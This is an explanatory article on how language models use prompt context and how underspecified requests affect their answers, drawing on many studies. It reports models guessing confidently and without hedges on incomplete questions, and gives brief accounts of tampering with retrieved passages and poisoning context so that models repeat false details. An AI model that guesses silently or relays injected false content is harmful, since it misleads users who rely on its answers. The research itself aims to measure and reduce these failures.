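# How large language models depend on the information in the prompt, and when they should ask for more

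## What a language model has to go on when it answers

A large language model is a program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on one. People usually type their requests in a sentence or two and often leave something out. Much of the time this does no harm, as when someone asks for a birthday poem without giving the friend's surname. But a child's medicine dose depends on the child's weight, and a model can produce a dose without being given the weight, in the same tone it would use if it had it. The way the model produces an answer helps explain how this can happen.

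### Weights and context

The model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because the software chooses partly at random among plausible continuations, the same question can get different answers.

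If c is the text the model starts from, and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(a₁ … aₙ | c) = P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn text into probabilities. During training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous amount of text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The weights are fixed once training ends, so a conversation doesn't change them. The probabilities therefore depend only on the weights and the input text c.

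The context, c, includes the operator's instructions, the conversation, any documents and any tool results. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", distinct from the text used in training.

When someone asks a language model "Which bin do I put out tonight?", the model can draw on what it learned in training, such as what goes in a recycling bin and that many towns collect paper and general waste in alternate weeks. This is trained-in knowledge, which research papers call parametric knowledge after the model's parameters, or weights. It doesn't include this week's collection calendar for the user's street, which the model can use only if it is in the context. The user can paste the calendar in, or a tool can fetch it from the town's website if the model has such a tool and the name of the street. The street name might come from a stored note. Anthropic's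 *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes how Claude writes down a preference during Tuesday's conversation and how the software then inserts the note ahead of the user's first message on Thursday. The weights are the same on both days, and the model has the preference on Thursday only because the note is in its context.

A model can also lose context during a conversation. When a conversation nears the maximum length, Anthropic's app has Claude summarize it and replaces the original with the summary, which may omit details. If a user mentioned her street two hours ago, the model may no longer have that information.

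If the calendar isn't in the prompt, the model can still produce an answer, because a missing fact doesn't stop the computation. "Recycling" is a likely enough word after "Tonight you should put out the". The model could also ask "Which street do you live on?", and how likely it is to do so depends on its training.

### Ambiguous and incomplete requests

A request is underspecified when it leaves more than one answer open, given everything the model has. It may be ambiguous, meaning that the user could be asking more than one thing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Or it may be incomplete. A parent who asks how much of a fever medicine to give a four-year-old has asked a clear question, but the dose depends on the child's weight, which the parent hasn't given. A request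 can also be both ambiguous and incomplete. If a parent who has just mentioned two daughters asks "How much should she have?", the model doesn't know which girl the parent means or how much she weighs.

The remedies differ because only the user can say which Annie she meant, whereas the child's weight is a fact about the world. The user already knows the answer, but the parent may have to find a scale, or the model might find the weight in a medical record without asking anyone.

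*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses multi-turn tests to track which facts a model requests, gives an exact definition of the incomplete case. It treats a problem as a set of variables and the rules that connect them. Some variables have known values and one is the target. The target is known if every way of filling in the other variables that obeys the rules gives it the same value. The problem is underspecified if at least two values are possible. For example, if the only clue to an animal is that it can swim, it could be a penguin or a dolphin. A missing fact therefore counts only if it could change the answer. A question about whether the medicine belongs in the fridge also leaves out the child's weight, but the weight doesn't affect the answer.

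Huang and colleagues argue that incomplete requests are harder to notice than ambiguous ones. They say that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are there in the words, whereas nothing in the words shows that a fact is missing, and a model can assume a value for it and carry on. That seems right about missing facts, but it is only sometimes true of ambiguity. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous only to someone who already knows that there have been several productions. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) cites a similar point from the paper on AmbigQA, the question collection that Su and Cardie used, which says that many of the collection's ambiguities become apparent only after looking at one or more Wikipedia pages.

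Researchers use "underspecified" and "ambiguous" in conflicting ways. Huang and colleagues reserve "underspecified" for incomplete requests and state that they do not study ambiguity. Su and Cardie apply the word to queries with several readings. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, includes names that could refer to more than one person or thing as a type of underspecification, so "Who played Annie?" could be underspecified by its definition but not by Huang and colleagues'. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), treats underspecification as a kind of ambiguity, while *AM-Bench* (2026), another agent test, treats ambiguity as a kind of underspecification. A figure for how often models ask about "underspecified" requests therefore means little unless the reader knows which requests were in the sample.

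### What a model can do about it

A model can respond to the parent's question by asking what the girl weighs. It can state an assumption, for example by giving the dose for sixteen kilos and telling the parent that it assumed this as a typical weight for a four-year-old. It can cover several cases with a short list of doses by weight. It can abstain, which means declining to answer, perhaps while advising the parent to call a pharmacist. Or it can answer silently, giving one dose without mentioning the weight it assumed.

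For a dose, the list by weight looks like the best of these, but covering several cases does not always work so well. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), long answers that merge several readings tend to be wordy and to leave the readings unstated. Readings can also contradict each other, and a database query may have no natural combined form when each reading calls for a different table. The paper proposes giving several answers, each next to the reading it belongs to. This saves a round of conversation but gives the user more to read. Su and Cardie's sample suggests how much more, since its 575 ambiguous questions split into 2,460 specific ones, a little over four each.

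Researchers mostly sort replies into broader categories than this. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) divides research agents' replies into "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware". "Unaware" covers agents that proceed without explicitly recognizing the gap, but the replies alone can't establish that an agent was unaware, because a model might detect a gap without mentioning it. Su and Cardie let their categories overlap, since one reply can contain both an answer and a question.

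### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose two models receive the same ten requests, four of which leave out a fact the answer needs. Model A answers all ten and gets only the six complete ones right. Model B answers those six correctly and asks a question about each of the other four. Both have an accuracy of 60%, because accuracy is the share of all requests that end in a right answer.

A and B differ in coverage and error rate. Coverage is the share of requests that a model answers. The error rate among answers given, which papers call selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses N for the number of requests, C for correct answers and E for errors, so coverage is (C + E)/N and the error rate is E/(C + E). Accuracy is C/N, which equals coverage multiplied by one minus the error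 rate. It is therefore 60% for both A, which has 100% coverage and a 40% error rate, and B, which has 60% coverage and no errors.

Neither number is enough on its own, as two more invented models show. Model C is model A with five of its ten answers withheld at random (the table gives the average result). Model D answers one easy request and declines the rest.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Accuracy | Coverage | Error rate among answers given |
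|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers everything | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| B: asks about the four | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| C: withholds five at random | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| D: answers one | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Model C has halved its wrong answers by answering half as many requests. A count of errors would show an improvement, though the answers it does give are as unreliable as before. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) raises this objection to ranking models by how often they hallucinate, and recommends comparing their error rates at equal coverage, that is, when they answer the same share of requests. Model D makes no mistakes, but it declines nine of its ten requests, so it helps only one person in ten. If it declined all ten, its error rate would be 0/0, which is undefined.

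Coverage still treats a good question the same as a flat refusal, although a parent who is asked a question can get a dose after one more reply. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) count a request for clarification as appropriate abstention and want evaluations to score it as a separate outcome. Their own two raters had marked many replies that only asked for the missing information as incorrect. In the portion that both scored, both marked all 19 such replies wrong. On review, the team reclassified 247 of the study's 1,420 factual replies as abstentions, 238 of which were replies to questions that didn't name the person or thing they were about.

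### The reference interview, and the first chatbots

Librarians faced this problem long before chatbots, and they call the conversation that deals with it the reference interview. Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, traces the practice to Samuel Swett Green, a librarian in Worcester, Massachusetts, who argued at the founding meeting of the American Library Association in 1876 that readers needed personal help as well as catalogs.

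The classic account is Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), which drew on long taped interviews with special librarians and information specialists and distinguished four stages of a question. It begins as a dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words (the visceral need), then becomes a rambling description in the head (the conscious need) and then a clear statement (the formalized need). The librarian usually receives the compromised need, a question that the person has recast to fit what the library's files seem able to deliver. A skilled librarian works backwards from that question. Taylor thought the person's motive was probably the most critical thing to find out, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. One request to verify that a certain place existed turned into a search for information on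 rat repellents.

Taylor's evidence was the testimony of librarians, and he wrote that no quantitative data on the process existed. Goldin reports some later support from field research by the library researcher Patricia Dewdney, who found that users got more helpful answers from librarians trained to ask about the person's situation and purpose. The idea of the compromised need applies easily to a chat window, where people also fit their requests to what they expect the machine to accept. One of Taylor's librarians complained about questions on paper that "you get no feedback with writing," and the same complaint applies to chat.

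Kuhn and colleagues found in 2022 that two versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, almost never asked for clarification. If a user typed "When did he land on the moon?" with Alan Bean in mind, the model would answer one of the many possible readings of the question. Telling the models to ask when a question was ambiguous had only a small effect. Yet the same models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones fairly reliably when the researchers showed them labeled examples and asked whether a new question was ambiguous. CLAM, an early prompting method, is based on this ability.

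Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*. With an ordinary prompt, both models got zero from human raters for helpful clarifying questions. When the prompt offered asking a clarifying question as an option, ChatGPT began asking them in general-interest conversations. Its questions there scored 17.6 for helpfulness, compared with 56.0 for the best system trained for the task. In conversations about finance, ChatGPT still scored zero until the prompt also included a worked example.

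Neither experiment compared the model with people doing the same task. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) did, using real conversations from English lessons, emotional support and charity fundraising. GPT-3.5 wrote the expert's next message at each turn. In the lessons it made 84.8% fewer clarification requests than the teachers, and in the other two settings it made none. The fundraising result means little, because the human persuaders asked for clarification in only 0.28% of their messages, and even the teachers did so in only 3.77%. The paper counted only questions about what the other person meant as clarification requests. It separately counted requests for further information, which are closer to what an incomplete request calls for. In the emotional support conversations, these made up 28% of the human supporters' messages and 11%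 of GPT-3.5's. In the English lessons, they made up about 12% for both the teachers and the model.

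## How the text in the prompt changes the answer

The context changes an answer by changing the probabilities of the next token. If the user asking about her bins pastes in a calendar that lists general waste for her street today, the probability of "general" should rise sharply. Attention connects the next word to that line of the calendar, which may be thousands of tokens back.

### Attention

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores every earlier token by how well it matches the current one, using criteria learned in training, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights.

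Suppose one sentence in the context holds the evidence for the answer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes its share of the attention as

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Other text can therefore take attention away from the evidence, but how much it takes depends on its scores. Say exp(s*) is 100 and each of a thousand unrelated tokens contributes 0.01. Together they add 10, so the evidence keeps 100/110, or 91%. One rival sentence that scores as high as the evidence cuts its share to 100/210, or 48%. By this arithmetic, a single line from last year's calendar could do more harm than pages of unrelated text.

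### Parts that copy and parts that recall

In 2022 researchers identified induction heads, attention heads that specialize in copying tokens that followed a similar pattern earlier in the text (recounted in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, 2026). If a letter mentions "Mrs. Okafor" and "Mrs." appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next.

In 2024 another group identified retrieval heads, which copy from long texts. To find them, researchers hide a sentence among irrelevant passages and ask the model about it. According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), a head's score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies into the answer. Fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). The score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase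 a passage or reason from it. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes a different kind, "contextual heads", which control the model's attention overall. In a small Llama model, only five heads ranked in the top twenty for both kinds.

Researchers have also found parts of models that recall facts from training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites work from 2024 that distinguishes memory heads, which mainly bring in knowledge from training, from context heads, which mainly bring in information from the prompt. Feed-forward modules, which are in every layer and process one position at a time, can also overwrite information from the prompt with knowledge from training. Both sources therefore affect the same probabilities, and readers can't tell from a fluent answer which one it came from.

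Attention is easier to measure than to interpret. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) increased models' attention to function tokens, such as punctuation, by 16–24%. This made no difference in two models, had mixed effects in a third and may have harmed a fourth. The experiment did not increase attention to the evidence itself, but its results are a reason to be cautious about blaming a wrong answer on low attention.

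### When the context contradicts trained-in knowledge

Early experiments on such conflicts seemed inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for a different answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the passages, because after a name swap the rest of the passage still fits the original person. That seems likely, but Jeripity Venkata's experiment didn't vary passage quality.

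That experiment used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. In the simplest condition, a sentence with a false answer came just before the question. In another, the model first answered unaided and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new, conflicting source. In a third, which used 100 questions, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

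| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

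By default, then, models usually follow the supplied text. Most models kept their own answer more often if they had already given it, especially about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. Instructions made the largest difference. When the prompt instructed them to answer only from the document, all five models gave its false answer almost every time. However, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without a document, so they often had no correct answer of their own for the false text to contradict.

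Whether a fact changes over time may affect a model's response to context more than the fact's popularity does. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote on this research, reports that changeability was the better predictor, and that context influenced models less on changeable facts. Unfortunately, those are the facts a user most needs to supply. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but those questions were mostly about things that don't change, such as a film's director.

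In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how the plausibility of a passage affects a model's answers. They first asked each model the same question in several wordings to establish its own answer. They then supplied passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction was that the pull of Mars's gravity had made them, and the absurd one was that a dance party had. When the task was to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

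Telling the model to use its own knowledge worked much less well for GPT-5.2 in Sun and colleagues' test than for GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's. The tests used different materials as well as different models. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from real sources that disagree, whereas Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and a warning. A user's own documents are probably more like the real sources. Both answers were defensible in Sun and colleagues' plausible cases, so a low score means that GPT-5.2 used the wrong source, not necessarily that it said something false. The opposite instruction, to rely only on the passage, also worked imperfectly. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its own knowledge.

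### Examples, position and length

Text in the prompt can also teach a task, and a model often does better on a problem after seeing a few solved ones. In 2022 Min and colleagues found that examples helped even when their answers were shuffled at random, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from showing what kind of task it is. In *Why does in-context learning fail sometimes?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested how the relevance of added context affected GPT-4's answers. On multiple-choice questions, examples closer to the question helped more. On open problems in physics and computer science, six graders gave the best marks to answers written with no added context and the worst to those written with the most relevant context. That context was sometimes the answer to a closely related problem, which may have led GPT-4 to follow the wrong steps. This result is only suggestive,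 because it rests on 160 answers and the graders often disagreed.

The "lost in the middle" experiments varied where the relevant information appeared in the prompt. Models had to answer a question from a set of documents or look up a value in a long list. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarizes the results: accuracy was highest when the relevant information was at the beginning or end, and fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. The pattern held in six model families, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

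In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) later tested whether length does harm even when the facts are in a good position. They put the facts first, the question last and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the material word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the software hid the filler from attention. Larger commercial models generally lost less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school math problems and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the math. Models did better when they copied out the relevant facts and then answered from a new, short prompt. On math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised a small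 Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Liu disputes that length alone lowers accuracy. In Liu's test, a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" appears somewhere in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. When that text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a small Qwen model gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When it was similar sentences about other codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across five models and shorter texts, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, and length explained at most 8%. Liu also argues that hiding the filler is a poor way to test the effect of length, because it leaves gaps between positions that don't occur in training. Hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points compared with no loss when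 the same filler was left visible.

These results don't fully settle the matter, because Liu's five models were all small and only had to look something up. On multiple-choice questions, adding about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the Qwen model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%. A longer prompt may therefore hurt reasoning even where it does little harm to lookup.

Large recent models still perform worse on long inputs. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered a model's overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 with its reasoning mode off lost 60.5%. Scores fell most on finding facts and answering questions from them, and less on understanding code. Part of the loss may come from missing text, because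 the test cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model.

### Irrelevant text

In 2023 Shi and colleagues found that a single irrelevant sentence could worsen a model's reasoning even in a short prompt. More recent tests show that the kind of irrelevant text matters a great deal. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added unneeded rules to four-step logic problems. Most of the open models it tested handled 32 extra rules, and several still scored 100% with 128, although a mid-sized DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% with 64. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the number of distractors fixed and made them more like the target. Accuracy fell in math problems and especially in analogies, where a distractor can suggest a different rule, but not in questions that named the people or things to follow.

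*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test with a numeric code hidden among 50 other sentences. Sentences about other kinds of code did not lower accuracy. One sentence with the same wording as the correct one but a different number cut accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two cut it to 33%, though each setting had only 15 trials. A person couldn't have told which code was right either, because nothing in the prompt indicated it. The same is true of the conflicting river codes in Liu's test. A useful reply would point out the conflict or ask about it, but both tests counted only the intended number as correct.

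*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material. The researchers took eleven existing tests and added a random document, an unrelated chat, or text that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with the random document, 19.6% with the chat and 38.3% with the look-alike text. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, its score fell from 87.3 to 85.0 with a random document and to 37.4 with look-alike text. Giving models tools such as search improved their results on the original tests but worsened them when the distracting text was added.

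The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters and is calculated from a harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. That model scored 0.8 out of 100 on one of the eleven tests. An ordinary average of its scores still falls by about 45%.

### The ChatGPT health study

The best-known warning about adding evidence to a prompt comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Queensland. In *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear*, Koopman and Zuccon (2023) asked ChatGPT 100 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether drinking vinegar will dissolve a stuck fish bone. It got 80% right. Accuracy was 63% when they added a web page about the treatment to the prompt, and 28% when the prompt also allowed the answer "unsure". CSIRO (2024) said in a news release that the more evidence ChatGPT gets, the less reliable it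 becomes.

The study does not support such a general claim. The researchers got the 63% from only 35 questions and a different prompt, in which they told ChatGPT to consider the web page along with its own knowledge. For each question they picked up to three pages in favor of the treatment and up to three against it, so many of the pages argued for the wrong answer. They also counted "unsure" as wrong. Allowing that answer had already lowered accuracy to 33% with no web page, so most of the fall to 28% had little to do with evidence.

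Zuccon and Koopman's preprint, *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023), compares ChatGPT's answers with and without a web page in the prompt. About half of the errors with a page were on questions that ChatGPT also got wrong without one. In the other half, the page turned a right answer into a wrong one. The pages rarely corrected a wrong answer. Koopman told CSIRO that the team was not sure why accuracy fell, but suggested that the evidence might add too much noise.

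Later studies suggest that a good document adds little when a model already answers well without it, but a bad one can make its answers much worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested three open models on health questions. When the questions were worded neutrally, the models got 86% to 95% right without documents, 91% to 93% with helpful documents and 58% to 64% with harmful ones. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) had experts check individual statements. They judged 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements factual when it cited a relevant passage, and a smaller share when it cited an irrelevant one.

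### Obeying an order to use only the documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search for passages and put them in the context before the model answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) examines what happens if someone alters the passages after the search has found them. The model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, received three passages and was told to answer only from them or to reply "Not enough information".

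Fasolino tested the model with unaltered text in three comparisons of 147 runs each, using 37 different questions about well-known subjects.

| What the model received | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieved passages | 114 | 15 | 18 |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0 | 0 | 147 |
| No passages, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 123 | 24 | 0 |

The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents and 77.6% with clean ones. It got eight questions right without documents but wrong with them, and in these cases the search had missed the passage it needed. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without documents and "Not enough information" with them. Given true but irrelevant passages, it got none of the 147 questions right, because it followed the instruction to answer only from the context and declined every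 time.

The comparison with no documents both removes the passages and lets the model use what it learned in training. Fasolino acknowledges this and points out that an instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense when there is no context. A run with irrelevant passages and permission to use knowledge from training would have shown how much of the effect came from the instruction. Some of the effect may come from the text itself. Jeripity Venkata reports that Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that an unrelated passage could keep models from giving an answer they had learned in training in more than 60% of cases.

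The documents also made the model's answers somewhat more reliable, which accuracy alone doesn't show. With clean passages the model gave 129 answers, of which 15 (11.6%) were wrong. Without passages it gave 147, of which 24 (16.3%) were wrong. It was right less often with documents because it declined to answer more often. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

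For the tampering test, Fasolino's program swapped names, changed numbers or inserted words such as "never". Sometimes it found nothing to change in a passage, so the results are grouped by how many passages it altered. Among questions the model had answered correctly with clean passages, it failed on 0.4% when no passages were altered, 35.7% with one altered, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with all three. With all three altered, the model declined to answer in 62.9% of runs and repeated a false detail in 15.2%. Some replies did both, quoting the false detail and then saying that the information was insufficient.

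The paper replaces an earlier version in which a coding error put an altered passage into a baseline that was meant to be clean. Fasolino withdraws that version's ranking of the three kinds of tampering. The exact rates apply to one small model and a few dozen questions, most of which it could already answer. The right passage would presumably have helped much more with facts the model had never learned.

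More text therefore helps only when the question needs it, but that doesn't mean prompts should be as short as possible. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks with up to 32 steps. As tasks grew longer, the agents' success fell faster when the software compressed their context. Padding the context left the rate of decline about the same. Trimming can remove a fact that a later step needs, just as a search can fail to find one.

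## How much answers worsen when information is left out

A fact the model needs may be missing from the context because the user never typed it. How much this worsens the answer is hard to measure, because a vague question may also be difficult for other reasons.

### Comparing a question with itself

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions from 13 collections. They then sorted the questions into three risk levels by how many of the six answers were wrong. Questions that lacked specifics had 2.38 times the odds of being in a riskier level. If a specific question had a 20% chance of this, a vague one would have about a 37% chance.

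According to the paper, this relationship may not be causal. People might ask vaguer questions about obscure subjects, which might also be the subjects models have learned least about. If so, adding the missing detail would not help much.

A matched pair avoids this problem by using the same question with and without one detail. *A Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Request Missing Information* (Shen, 2025) gives an example from math. A function satisfies f(x) = f(x − 2) + 3 for every x, and f(2) = 4. What is f(6)? Adding 3 twice gives 10. Without the rule, f(6) could be any number, although the question still looks like ordinary homework. If a model does worse on the version without the rule, the topic's difficulty can't be the reason, because the topic is the same.

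### Removing the subject of a question

Sadi and colleagues paired each of 142 factual questions with a shorter version that left out the person or thing the question was about, and put both versions to five open-weight models. Both versions had the same answer key. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| Outcome | Complete question | Subject left out |
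|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the subject was missing, a user was about half as likely to get a right answer, and almost as likely to get a wrong one, as when it was included. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Sadi and colleagues link this guessing to tests that give no credit for asking.

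The two error rates cover somewhat different questions, because the models didn't answer all the short ones. If they had mostly asked for more information on the easy questions, the error rate would have risen even if guessing did no harm. A stricter comparison uses only the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. The model was right only with the subject in 97 of these cases and right only without it in 20, a net loss of 77 right answers, or 16% of the cases.

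The same study shows how much a comparison between unmatched questions can overstate the effect of missing information. Before scoring the replies, the team registered a prediction comparing complete general-knowledge questions with shortened specialist ones. The error rates were 28.9% and 67.2%, a gap of 38 percentage points. But the specialist questions were harder for all five models, and the overall gap between complete and shortened questions was only 13 points.

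The models differed more in how well they guessed than in how often they asked. Gemma 3 27B asked or declined on 33.1% of the short questions and Nemotron 3 Super on 35.2%. But Gemma's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

Across the short and complete questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", so readers got little warning. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to the short questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the lack of a hedge was still not much reassurance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to short questions (5.7%) named the subject they assumed or pointed out that something was missing. This count comes from a search for set phrases, which may have missed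 a few.

The exact figures warrant some caution. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the study included no proprietary models, so the best current systems may do better. The team used an AI system to help find the 247 labels that it corrected after scoring. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the prompt didn't show, so even their complete versions were unanswerable. With those questions excluded, leaving out information raises the error rate from 34.1% to 48.8%, a slightly larger increase than when they are included.

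Some of the short questions also still contained strong hints about the answer. The averages therefore combine questions missing almost all of their information with questions missing very little, and the drop for a question with no remaining clues is probably larger than 13 points.

### When removing a fact seems to do no harm

A test can show only a small drop in accuracy even when the missing fact was essential. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on questions from CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes what causes what, gives some probabilities and asks, for instance, whether a treatment would make an outcome more likely. Deleting the background and the description of the causes lowered the models' accuracy by 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers deleted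 probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Clarke and colleagues think the models had learned the question generator's patterns, probably because CLADDER questions were in their training data. In many of the complete questions, a model can find the answer by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A small drop in accuracy on this test doesn't show that a model can answer well without the facts, because a real user's question won't come from the same generator.

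Removing information can even raise a model's score. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed premises from finance exam questions until no single answer was justified. On the English questions, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, but the score of the open model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 69.7% to 86.7%. In the paper's example, the revised question has new answer options as well as fewer facts, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The revised question is how far a bond's yield will fall, and nothing in the text determines which of the four figures offered is right. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 basis points and put its confidence at 85. A model that matches the answer key on a question like that does so by luck or pattern-matching, which wouldn't help an investor.

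### Putting the missing details back

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* runs the experiment in reverse. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle took questions from four widely used test collections and had a small model, Qwen3-4B, judge which were underspecified. The underspecified share ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. These shares are rough, because the model agreed with existing labels only 71% of the time, and with those on a smaller, expert-checked set 77% of the time.

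GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the underspecified questions in every collection. That comparison is between different questions, so each model also rewrote the questions for the other to answer. The table shows the scores on the original and rewritten versions, measured by how much the reply's words overlapped with an accepted answer.

| Collection | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
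|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, all except Gemini's on TriviaQA, where the questions usually contain enough information already. All eight rose on a second measure, in which a language model judged whether the reply matched the accepted answer.

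The paper calls these gains an upper bound because the rewriting model could see the correct answer. The model was told to make the question lead to that answer "without dispute", which nobody who needs the answer could do. The rewrites may also contain hints. The paper reports very little overlap in wording between the new questions and the answers, but a question can narrow the options without using any of the same words.

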